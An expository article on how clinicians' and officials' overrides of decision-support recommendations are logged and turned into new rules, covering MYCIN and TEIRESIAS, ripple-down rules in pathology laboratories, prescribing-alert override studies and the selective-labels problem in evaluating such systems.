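# Human overrides of AI recommendations as feedback: how clinicians' and officials' corrections become new rules

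## What an override is and how it can become a rule

An override is a person's decision to reject or modify a computer system's recommendation. For example, a doctor keeps a patient in hospital when the software recommends discharge, or a hotline worker opens an inquiry into a family with a low risk score. Since the medical expert systems of the 1970s, developers have tried to learn from overrides by recording what the person did, comparing it with what happened afterwards, and changing the system if the person turns out to have been right. The main difficulty is interpreting these records, because people sometimes override good advice or accept bad advice, and the records can't show what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

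### Three responses and one record

A person can accept a recommendation, modify it or reject it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical framework from the company Altitude, treats acceptance as carrying out the recommendation as it stands, modification as doing something different but related, and rejection as taking another course. Modifying and rejecting are both overrides. When the system drafts a text, a person's change to it is called an "edit". The researchers argue that developers learn more from a modification than from a rejection. For example, a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug at half the dose shows that the advice was roughly right but the dose was too high.

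Existing logs often group these responses together. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. In 302 of them, the prescriber's stated reason was "will monitor as recommended" or "will adjust dose as recommended". Those prescribers dismissed the alert but said they would follow part of its advice, and a log with a single category called "overridden" records them as refusals.

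A record worth keeping has seven parts. The table compares them with the legal minimum in the United States, where the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certified health record software. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists what this software must be able to store when a clinician gives feedback on a recommendation.

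| Part of the record | Example | In ONC's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| The case | What the chart showed at that moment | Not listed |
| The recommendation | Discharge today | Yes ("intervention") |
| The response | Rejected | Yes ("action taken") |
| The action taken | Admitted to a monitored bed | Not listed separately |
| The person | A second-year resident | Yes ("user") |
| The reason | Lives alone, unsteady on her feet | Only where the user gives feedback |
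| The later outcome | Deteriorated on the second day | Not listed |

ONC's list adds the date and the location. It applies to what the rule calls evidence-based interventions, a separate category from predictive ones. A revision that takes effect on 28 December 2026 removes several other decision-support duties but keeps this one, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

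If the record omits the action taken, developers know that the doctor rejected the advice but not what she preferred. The outcome comes weeks later, perhaps as a blood pressure reading at 30 days or a hospital stay within 90, so the software needs an outcome link, a stored connection between the recommendation, the response and what later happened in that case. The record should also identify the person and describe the case, because override rates vary with both. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that, in an academic emergency department, residents overrode 64% of medication alerts and faculty physicians 56%, and that doctors overrode 69% of alerts for the mildest cases and 57% for the gravest.

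The reason for an override is the hardest part to collect. In two Saudi hospitals, staff selected no reason for 37.7% of overridden medication alerts, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that the alert was overridden. They typed an explanation for fewer than one override in 200. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* classes 68% of those typed entries as nonsense, such as "CCCC". Singh and colleagues would therefore limit the clinician's input to one or two clicks and infer the rest from what the clinician does next.

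### From the log to a change

The path from a single override to a new rule has nine steps:

1. Log every recommendation with its response, the accepted ones included.
2. Find the reason, by asking the person or by reading the notes where the menu entry is empty.
3. Group similar cases. One odd override proves little, and a run of them with a common feature may be a pattern.
4. Link outcomes to each case as they come in.
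5. Propose a change, in words exact enough that two people would apply it to the same cases.
6. Test it on past cases, which means counting every case that the change would have touched, whether or not anyone objected at the time.
7. Approve it, with a named person answerable for the decision.
8. Watch what it does once it is live.
9. Retire it when the reason for it has gone.

Grouping overrides sometimes reveals a fault unrelated to the advice. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new patient's home medications that appeared when physicians opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another version appeared when an outpatient clinician merely opened the patient's record. Those clinicians had good reason to dismiss these reminders, and the remedy is to change when they appear and for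 whom.

Steps eight and nine get the least attention, although official guidance covers both. In its risk management framework, NIST, the US standards institute, calls for periodic review and for procedures to phase systems out safely. It also asks for monitoring plans that include user input, "appeal and override" and change management, as reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. However, NIST (2026) describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as nascent. If a change stops the system from making some recommendation, nobody can override that recommendation any more, so the log can't show whether dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues advise periodically bringing such recommendations back on test cases and keeping a list of what the system no longer recommends.

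Step five produces an escalation rule, a revised checklist or a retrained model. An escalation rule sends a defined kind of case to a person, or to a more senior one, without changing the model. For example, a rule might say that "a senior doctor reviews every proposed discharge of a patient with a new heart rhythm disturbance". Anyone can read such a rule, and a hospital can switch it off in an afternoon. A revised checklist changes the written yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. If clinicians keep rejecting discharge plans that name no follow-up appointment, the developers add "names a follow-up appointment" and score later outputs against it. Retraining changes the model itself. The developers fit it again on newer records, including those made while it was in use. Whatever it learns from the overrides is then stored in its numerical parameters, which clinicians cannot read as they would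 a written rule. The model's earlier advice has also shaped those records, which creates a feedback loop.

### Why people override

Which of these products fits, if any, depends on why the person disagreed. Singh and colleagues distinguish five sources of disagreement and turn them into a formal classification, using examples from chronic disease care.

Sometimes a clinician overrides a recommendation because they know a fact that the system lacks. For example, a patient mentions that he stopped taking his tablets, and the chart does not show it. The recommendation may have been right based on the chart but wrong for this patient, and the solution is to get the fact into the record or to keep a person at that point in the process. In other cases, the clinician disagrees with the system about the same data, as when an experienced internist rejects a heart failure drug because the patient's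 potassium is 5.6. Of all overrides, this kind gives the most direct evidence against a recommendation, though one internist can be wrong.

The other sources of overrides have little to do with the quality of the advice. A doctor may agree with a recommendation but have no time to counsel the patient at this visit. A clinic's protocol may require a cardiologist's signature first, or the clinician may lack the skill to act on the advice. Singh and colleagues describe a nurse practitioner, two years out of training, who knows that guidelines favour the recommended drug but has never started a patient on it alone, and so refers the patient to a cardiologist. If developers treated many such referrals as evidence against the drug, they would teach the system to stop recommending a treatment that works. Singh and colleagues call this error suppression bias.

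A clinician's stated reason for an override does not show whether the override was appropriate. The most common reasons across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* include "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before", which prescribers can select whether or not they have considered the alert carefully. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 primary care overrides inappropriate, most often because the drug combination could cause serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction, or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

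### Why an acceptance proves little

Logged acceptances can be unreliable too, because users may accept a system's output without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

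In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both kinds of error. They gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 fictional cases each, ten with correct recommendations and eleven with deliberately wrong ones. The clinicians accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). The rejections include 50 cases in which the software recorded no answer. Correct recommendations made up 23% of all rejections, and wrong ones made up 40% of all acceptances.

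Those last two shares depend heavily on how often the system errs, and this one erred more than half the time by design. If clinicians rejected correct and wrong recommendations at the same rates with a system that was right in 950 cases out of 1,000, they would reject about 156 of the correct recommendations and 25 of the 50 wrong ones, so 86% of their overrides would be mistakes. Real clinicians would probably adjust to a better system, so the figure is not a forecast. But the same habits of judgement can make overrides mostly right in one hospital and mostly wrong in another, which is why developers want data on outcomes as well as responses.

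### A worked example: 1,000 discharges

Outcomes pose a separate problem, as an invented example shows. A hospital's model recommends discharge for 1,000 emergency patients. Clinicians discharge 900 and override the advice for the other 100, whom they admit. Ten of the admitted patients deteriorate, and 18 of the discharged patients return seriously ill.

That is 10% against 2%, so the clinicians seem to have picked out sicker patients. The figures do not show whether admission helped those 100 patients, because nobody observed what would have happened if they had been discharged. Perhaps 30 of them would have fallen seriously ill at home and the ward prevented 20 of those crises. Perhaps the same 10 would have deteriorated anywhere. Or perhaps only 5 would have deteriorated at home, and the other 5 caught an infection on the ward. The two outcomes are also not quite the same, since nurses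 on a monitored ward notice deterioration that might go unseen at home.

How would the hospital have fared if it had followed the model every time? Somewhere between none and all of the 100 would have come back seriously ill, which puts the total between 18 and 118 per 1,000. No further study of these outcomes narrows that range without added assumptions. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the general form. Let *c* be the harm of a needless admission relative to that of a dangerous discharge. The uncertainty about how the model alone compares with the clinicians then has the width

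(1 + *c*) × (share of cases in which the model recommends discharge and the clinician admits).

When *c* is zero, this is 0.10, which represents the 100 patients in 1,000 already counted. It is 0.11 if a needless admission does a tenth as much harm as a dangerous discharge. As people override more often, their records provide less information about the advice they overrode.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* in 2017. Records show only the outcome of the action taken, so the decisions under study determine which cases have a known outcome (a "label" in machine learning). In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) extends the point to decisions that screen people in or out generally. *Leveraging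 Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) models it for child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is visible only if a worker screens the call in.

The hospital can test a model that is stricter than its clinicians about sending people home, but not one that is more lenient. D'Amour recalls the same problem from advising a small-loans company that wanted to test a model against its loan officers. The company could check repayment records for loans that an officer granted and the model would have refused, but it had no such records for loans that an officer refused and the model would have granted. Comparing the 100 admitted patients with discharged patients who look similar on paper is of limited help, because the clinicians may have acted on things that no one wrote down.

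Medicine has long known this problem as verification bias, and it can teach a model the wrong pattern as well as leave gaps in the data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting which tested patients would need a stent or bypass. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the outcomes differ, but a score below 0.5 means that the models tended to rank safer patients as being at higher risk. The researchers attribute this to doctors testing patients with normal-looking ECGs only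 when something else alarms them, so that among tested patients a normal ECG goes together with disease. Similarly, if clinicians admit people with normal vital signs only when they look very ill, a model retrained on the 100 admitted patients alone may learn that normal vital signs are dangerous.

### Testing a rule on the cases that nobody overrode

Suppose the hospital reviews its 100 overrides and finds that 60 of the patients lived alone. It might then propose an escalation rule under which a senior clinician reviews every proposed discharge of a patient who lives alone. Sixty per cent looks like a strong pattern, and someone who had logged only the overrides would probably approve the rule.

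Clinicians accepted the recommendation to discharge 900 patients. Of the 140 who lived alone, 3 returned seriously ill (2.1%), as did 15 of the other 760 (2.0%). Living alone strongly predicted that a clinician would override (60 of 200 such patients, against 40 of the other 800), but it did not predict which discharged patients would return seriously ill. The rule would add 140 senior reviews per 1,000 recommendations, and even if every review were infallible, it could prevent only 3 returns, or one for every 47 reviews. A rule drawn from overrides must pass this test on accepted cases before anyone adopts it.

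The rule may still be useful despite failing the test, because three returns among 140 patients are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. Selective labels also apply here, since the 140 are the patients left after clinicians held back the 60 who worried them most. The clinicians may admit people who live alone out of habit, or they may be choosing well among them, in which case the existing arrangement already does what the rule would do. The hospital could find out by giving the extra senior review to a random half of the patients who live alone. D'Amour explains that when people make the final decision under two arrangements, a randomised comparison identifies the difference in the arrangements' errors exactly, even though the outcomes of the rejected actions stay hidden. This result assumes that a patient's outcome depends on the decision and not on how the clinician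 reached it.

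## 1976 to 2006: experts correct a program by writing its next rule

The expert systems of the 1970s applied if-then rules that programmers had drawn from long interviews with specialists. Most medical problems had too few recorded cases for a program to derive the rules itself, so when a specialist disagreed with a conclusion, the obvious remedy was to write another rule. Over the next thirty years, researchers made writing a rule so quick that a pathologist could do it in a minute or two during ordinary work. They also found a way to stop a new rule from making certain earlier answers wrong. In all of these systems, though, a conclusion counted as a mistake if the specialist disagreed with it, regardless of what later happened to the patient.

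### A session with TEIRESIAS

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that identified the bacteria likely to be causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes three components: one conducted the consultation, one explained the conclusions, and one let experts update the rules. Randall Davis, a computer scientist, wrote TEIRESIAS so that experts could update the rules without a programmer.

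*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session from December 1975. MYCIN had attributed a patient's bloodstream infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The user replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* were missing.

TEIRESIAS had recorded every rule that MYCIN used, and it displayed the one behind the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. Under Rule 184, a bacterium of unknown family with a certain shape, staining result and tolerance of oxygen is weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* (0.3 on a scale up to 1). The user accepted the rule but objected that MYCIN should have identified the family as Enterobacteriaceae, a large group that includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS then listed two rules that could have established this. One applied only when the laboratory had no result from a gram stain, a standard dye test,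 and the other only to infections caught in hospital. The user judged both rules correct, but neither fitted this patient, so a rule had to be missing.

The user typed in a rule: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body) and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misread the two conditions as four, and the user edited them back to two.

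TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with a statistical summary of six existing rules about bacterial families. Rules with conditions on the sample site and the infection usually also had one on where the bacterium had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposed a third condition, entry through the gut, taking "gut" from this patient's record. The user agreed. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, *Pseudomonas* was gone from the results and the two missing bacteria were included. The new rule fixed three errors because knowing the family blocked Rule 184 and allowed another rule to apply.

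TEIRESIAS stored the new rule with its author, its date, the patient whose case had prompted it and a written reason. Davis made the reason compulsory because MYCIN's experts had sometimes found an old rule that seemed to make no sense and wondered why anyone had added it.

The demonstration was an easy test, because Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule and then played the expert who restored it. He thought the method best suited to a nearly finished program, where only one or two rules may be missing. Comparing a new rule with similar ones is also risky, because if the existing rules are wrong, the suggestions will push the expert towards the same mistake. Even in the demonstration, the condition about the gut may have made the rule too narrow, because the program chose it to fit one patient.

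*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, calls the experiment highly successful but says that the collaborating specialists never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely. In practice, a programmer made the changes they asked for, reran a library of old cases overnight and reported any unwanted differences in the results to them. This process was slow but necessary because a rule that corrects one case can cause errors in cases the program had handled correctly. The developers had hoped that experts could add rules without looking at the existing ones, but some experts needed to see similar rules first, particularly to decide how strong the evidence was. Experts also sometimes had to understand how the program would combine the rules.

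### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and colleagues met the same difficulty in Sydney while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They noticed that experts defended their judgements rather than really reporting how they had reached them, and that the defence changed with the alternative in front of them. In a 1990 paper, which Compton summarises in *Ripple Down Rules*, he and R. Jansen concluded that experts should add knowledge one case at a time. An expert may struggle to state a general rule for an underactive thyroid but can easily point out how one patient differs from another.

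Ripple-down rules are built on that comparison. Each rule is kept with the case that prompted it, called its cornerstone case, and the basic version works as follows:

1. The program tests a rule. If the condition holds, it adopts the rule's conclusion for the moment and goes on to that rule's exceptions. If the condition fails, it goes on to the next alternative at the same level.
2. When no rules remain to test on that path, the conclusion comes from the last rule whose condition held.
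3. If the expert rejects the conclusion, the program retrieves that rule's cornerstone case and lists the features that distinguish the new case from it.
4. The expert gives the right conclusion and picks at least one feature from the list, which becomes the condition of a new rule.
5. The program attaches the new rule where the testing stopped and stores the new case with it.

An invented thyroid example shows two corrections. The pituitary gland releases more thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) when the thyroid produces too little of its own hormone. Free T4 is a measure of that hormone in the blood, and thyroxine tablets contain the same hormone.

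| Patient | TSH | Free T4 | Takes thyroxine | Age | Comment the pathologist wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | No | 61 | Underactive thyroid |
| B | High | Normal | No | 34 | Mildly underactive thyroid, repeat the test |
| C | High | Low | Yes | 58 | Thyroxine dose may be too low |

The program starts with one rule, which the pathologist wrote for patient A: if TSH is high, comment "underactive thyroid". Patient B's TSH is also high, so B gets the same comment, and the pathologist rejects it. The program lists two differences between the patients, B's normal free T4 and B's age. The pathologist picks the free T4.

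Patient C then arrives. C meets rule 1 and fails rule 2, because C's free T4 is low, so the comment is again "underactive thyroid". That is true but unhelpful for someone already on treatment. The program compares C with A, whose rule produced the comment, and the pathologist picks "takes thyroxine". The rules now look like this:

- **Rule 1:** if TSH is high, "underactive thyroid" (cornerstone case A).
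  - **Rule 2,** an exception to rule 1: if free T4 is normal, "mildly underactive thyroid, repeat the test" (cornerstone case B).
  - **Rule 3,** an exception to rule 1 that the program tests only if rule 2 fails: if the patient takes thyroxine, "thyroxine dose may be too low" (cornerstone case C).

Patient A still gets the right comment, because the pathologist gave each exception a feature that A lacks. Patient B meets rule 2 and never reaches rule 3. The same reasoning works for a tree of any size. Every cornerstone case ends at its own rule, and a new exception affects only cases that used to end at the rule it corrects. Only one cornerstone case ends there, and the expert has named a feature that excludes it. The program therefore needs only one comparison, whether it has ten rules or 2,000.

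Cases that the program did not store have no such protection. If the pathologist had picked B's age and written "if the patient is under 40", Patient A's comment would not change, but every patient under 40 with a seriously underactive thyroid would get the comment for a mild one. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. They credit Brian Gaines, another researcher in the field, with suggesting that every case be stored and each new rule tested against all of them.

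### PEIRS, and the problem of repeated rules

The first large system of this kind was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, which St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used from 1991 to 1995. It added comments to blood test reports for the doctors who had ordered the tests. A pathologist wrote over 950 rules in nine months as part of his routine duties, covering thyroid tests, blood gases and some other groups of tests. PEIRS ended with about 2,000 rules, only about 200 of which were written before it went into routine use. Kang, Preston and Compton report in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that the hospital needed a programmer only to set up the data at the start.

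The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them. A pathologist checked its comments, so a wrong one had a fair chance of prompting a correction. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it and receive comments back.

Its main technical drawback was that it allowed only one conclusion per case. Some patients take amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid, and the pathologist may want to mention this on the report. In the example above, such a patient might end at rule 1, 2 or 3. The pathologist would have to write an amiodarone rule under each, with a comment that combined the amiodarone note with that rule's conclusion, and do the same under any exceptions added later.

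Kang and colleagues describe multiple-classification ripple-down rules, the version that solved this problem. The program tests all the top-level rules, then the exceptions to each rule that applies, so several paths can each produce a comment. The pathologist writes the amiodarone rule once, at the top level. If a comment is wrong and needs no replacement, the pathologist adds a "stopping rule", an exception with an empty conclusion.

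Protecting old cases then takes more work, because many cornerstone cases can reach a rule at the top. The program shows the expert one of these cases, the expert picks a distinguishing feature, and the program discards every cornerstone case that the feature excludes. They repeat this with the remaining cases until the new rule wrongly covers none. Thousands of cases may be stored, but Compton and colleagues report that experts usually needed to look at only two or three.

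For a larger test, Kang and colleagues replaced the human expert with a program that picked features using rules a learning algorithm had derived from the data. They tried this on chess endgames, noughts and crosses and thyroid tests. On cases held back for testing, the method's error rates were comparable to the learning algorithm's, though the algorithm did slightly better once it had seen many cases. A simulated expert that picked features at random did worse, which suggests that the method depends on the quality of the corrections as well as on where the program puts them.

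### Warning about unfamiliar cases

None of this worked unless a person checked the program's output, and most checks found no errors. In 1996, Compton and colleagues tried to limit checking to cases outside the program's experience. They started from a stock example of an expert system's lack of common sense, in which a program diagnoses pregnancy in a man because his laboratory results fit and nobody has entered a rule that only women become pregnant.

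Their method, "prudence", is an early escalation rule. For each path through the rules, the program records every value it has seen for each item of data, or the lowest and highest for numbers. A value outside that set or range triggers a warning, and an expert reviews the case. For example, if every patient who reached rule 1 was between 40 and 75 years old, a newborn's result would trigger a warning. If the expert accepts the program's conclusion, the program adds the new value to the set or widens the range. Otherwise, the expert writes a new rule, which starts its own record with that case.

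In an earlier study, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system with these warnings switched on. The program flagged every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. The 1996 work used a simulated expert and 21,822 thyroid cases, starting with no rules. The program flagged 92% of its errors and gave false warnings in about 15% of cases. An expert would have had to check 17% to 18% of the cases, and about 0.2% of all cases would have contained an error that the program did not flag.

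Those figures come from a run in which the simulated expert corrected every error, flagged or not. A working laboratory that relied on the warnings could not do that. When the researchers allowed corrections only after a warning, the share of errors that the program flagged fell from 92% to 86%, and undetected errors rose to about 0.4% of cases. Half of the missed errors in that run occurred because an earlier error had gone unflagged, so nobody had added the rule that would have prevented the later one. This is a small feedback loop of the kind described earlier.

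Most of the other missed errors involved combinations. A patient might have several slightly abnormal results, each familiar on its own, that meant something different together. The program did worse on noughts and crosses, missing 28% of errors, because the value of one square means little without the others.

False warnings could be equally predictable. A very high TSH makes an underactive thyroid more certain, yet a TSH higher than any in earlier cases would trigger a warning about that diagnosis. Compton and colleagues proposed letting experts write a second set of rules to cancel such warnings, but had not tested the idea.

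The thyroid results measure agreement with an older program, GARVAN-ES1. The researchers used its answers as the "correct" ones, for consistency, and derived the simulated expert from the same data, so any error GARVAN-ES1 made would count as a right answer. The experiment still shows that a simple record of past cases can direct a reviewer to most disagreements, which is useful even if the reviewer is sometimes wrong.

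### Thousands of rules in commercial laboratories

Members of the PEIRS group and their associates founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, to sell the method. Its software uses the multiple-classification version. The contents of the company's *Guide to Knowledge Builder 7.7* (2020) still include the difference list and the check of cornerstone cases among the steps for writing a rule.

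The best-known data come from a pathology laboratory that Compton and colleagues described in 2006. Its pathologists added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, and the software interpreted 6 million cases. According to company data, adding a rule typically took a minute or two. At two minutes each, 16,000 rules would take about 530 hours, or 18 hours a month for the whole laboratory. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports similar results for one set of 3,000 rules that grew over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours on it in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. This evidence suggests that experts can maintain a very large set of rules in little time, without a programmer, and that the work does not grow with the number of rules. These figures exclude the time spent checking reports, which was probably greater in most laboratories.

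Developers have also used ripple-down rules to correct software they did not want to rebuild. *Paul Compton's home page* describes systems in which another program's conclusion stands unless a rule overrides it, including a 2023 credit-risk system that corrects a machine-learning model. Correction rules for language-model agents work in a similar way.

*Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013), a white paper for the vendor, covers 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. Of these, 85.4% went to the referring doctor without a human check. Compton invented the method with colleagues and holds a small stake in the company.

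The software counts how often staff have left a given comment unchanged. Once the pathologist trusts the comment, he or she sets the percentage of reports with that comment to release without review, and the software randomly selects the rest for review. These random checks are sensible because they can reveal a rule that has stopped working. But the release rate reflects local policy as much as accuracy. Among laboratories using the software for thyroid tests, the rate ranged from 73% to 98%. Compton also cites two evaluations of Valab, a different laboratory system, in which experts who inspected the same reports would have released between 75% and 95% of them.

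Compton goes further and concludes that the software gave appropriate advice in 98.5% of cases. He counts the reports that staff changed, about 1.5% of the total, as errors and treats all the others as correct. But staff looked at only 14.6% of the reports. The other 85.4% count as correct because no one saw them, and an unseen report is weaker evidence of good advice than one a reviewer accepted. The random checks could have provided an error rate for the types of report that laboratories usually release unread, but the white paper does not give one.

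The edits are also hard to interpret. Staff changed about 10% of the reports they checked, and only 3.5% of those changes led to a new rule. Some edits removed notes that the software had written for the laboratory's own staff. Trainees liked to adjust the wording, and the senior pathologist who wrote the rules sometimes preferred the original. For these reasons Compton regards the rate of new rules, 0.3% of checked reports, as the best measure of real errors. That rate filters out trivial edits, but it depends on one senior person's view of what deserves a rule. A laboratory that reported on bone density wrote rules for 53% of its changed reports, perhaps because it sent doctors long letters and kept refining them.

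For one set of rules, the share of checked reports that staff changed fell to zero without anyone adding more rules. Compton suggests that the staff had decided their small changes were not worth making. Automation bias would produce the same log, so they may also have stopped reading the reports closely.

### Corrections without outcomes

When a pathologist disagreed with the program, these systems treated the pathologist as right. The pathologist's condition became the rule, and the case was stored to protect that judgement from later changes. This is often reasonable for a laboratory comment, because whether a TSH of 12 is high does not depend on what happens to the patient next month. It is less reasonable when the comment recommends a treatment or another test, because a pathologist can be wrong about what helps, and no rule would change as a result. Laboratories often had the patient's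 next blood test on record and could have compared it with the comment.

A recent comparison from England suggests why that would have been worth doing. In *Adding interpretative comments to results of thyroid function tests from patients*, Mallorie, James and colleagues studied almost 50,000 primary care patients who took thyroxine between 2016 and 2023. The laboratory in Buckinghamshire added comments to nearly all their thyroid tests, and a consultant wrote the ones for abnormal results. The laboratory in Oxford added none. The typical TSH was within the normal range for 83.4% of patients in Buckinghamshire and 83.9% in Oxford. Stable patients were retested on time more often in Buckinghamshire, but unstable patients were retested on time more often in Oxford.

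The researchers did not assign patients at random, the two laboratories used slightly different normal ranges, and the comments did not come from ripple-down rules. But the comments covered the same topics as many of the rules in PEIRS and its successors, and they made no clinically important difference. They may have been correct, but Mallorie and colleagues estimate that a full-time general practitioner (GP) looks after about 80 patients with an underactive thyroid, so most GPs would already know what a high TSH means.

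Comments may help more with conditions that general practitioners rarely see. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* cites a 2016 study by Bender and colleagues on familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder that causes very high cholesterol. Comments that specifically suggested referral to a specialist increased the number of cases doctors detected.

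## Prescribing alerts: from counting overrides to rewriting the alerts

A pathologist using ripple-down rules could turn a disagreement into a new rule within minutes, but a doctor who disagrees with a prescribing alert can usually only dismiss it. The hospital often buys its drug rules from a commercial supplier, other staff maintain them, and the doctor's reason goes into a log that few hospitals used to read. Some hospitals have since used these logs to rewrite or remove alerts on a large scale. Most of the research measures how many alerts were eliminated, and very little of it examines what happened to patients afterward.

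### How an alert fires, and why overrides became a worry

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of drug rules. If the order meets a rule's conditions, an alert "fires". An interruptive alert opens a window that the doctor must answer before continuing, usually by cancelling the order, changing it, or overriding the alert and picking a reason from a menu. A passive alert appears next to the order without blocking it.

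Doctors at a Seoul hospital with passive alerts don't have to respond to them, so researchers infer overrides from the orders. If a doctor leaves two interacting drugs in place after a warning, the researchers count it as an override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that this method agreed with clinicians' reading of the charts 95% of the time.

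Simple rules can trigger many alerts. In the two Saudi hospitals mentioned earlier, a doctor prescribing 9 mg of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, has to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software may flag them as duplicate prescriptions. Duplicate-drug alerts made up almost 80% of all alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and that doctors overrode 94% of them.

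Alerts that doctors rightly override waste time and may cause alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts without reading them. Cha, Jung and colleagues looked for signs of fatigue in 2.7 million alerts sent to 993 doctors at the Seoul hospital over 18 months (*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, 2020). The override rate rose more steeply after about a year. It was about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and it rose most among doctors who received the most alerts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would doctors gradually learning which alerts they could safely ignore. The researchers did not check whether the overrides were appropriate.

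### Were the overrides mistakes?

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the review of 23 studies cited earlier, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate also varied widely.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
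| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older people | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Even these ranges may be too narrow. The review's data include an outpatient study in which only 12% of kidney-related overrides were appropriate. Results can also differ widely between similar settings. In one intensive care study, reviewers judged none of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, and in another they judged 82% appropriate.

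The review suggests that hospitals looking to cut alerts start with those for duplicate drugs, allergies and the formulary (the hospital's list of approved drugs), because doctors were usually right to override them. That advice would have been risky in Saudi Arabia, where reviewers approved 86% of the duplicate-drug overrides they sampled, but only 62% of those for ordinary allergy alerts and 43% of those for a separate category called "new drug allergy". A hospital therefore has to review its own overrides before it cuts any alerts.

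Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, judge an override by checking the patient's chart against written criteria drawn from guidelines and earlier studies. They might check whether the patient had taken the same drug combination before, or whether the dose suited the patient's kidneys. They decide whether the override was reasonable given the chart, regardless of whether the patient was later harmed. Reviewers in these studies agreed closely, scoring 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be poor at identifying dangerous overrides.

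Frequent overrides can indicate a weak alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. It judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, although doctors had not overridden 182 of the 382. The study did not review drugs whose alerts doctors rarely overrode, so it does not show how much worse these alerts were than the rest.

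Only five of the 23 studies in the review looked at adverse drug events (harm caused by a medicine), and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, cite an earlier finding that inappropriate overrides raise the risk about sixfold. This is the best evidence that chart review identifies overrides that matter to patients. Heeding the alerts might not have removed the whole difference, though, because sicker patients take more drugs and may have both more inappropriate overrides and more adverse events.

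### What angry comments revealed

To repair its alerts, a hospital usually starts with the ones users override most and reads the free-text comments on them. If staff find a fault in an alert, they can narrow the conditions that trigger it, rewrite its text, make it passive or switch it off.

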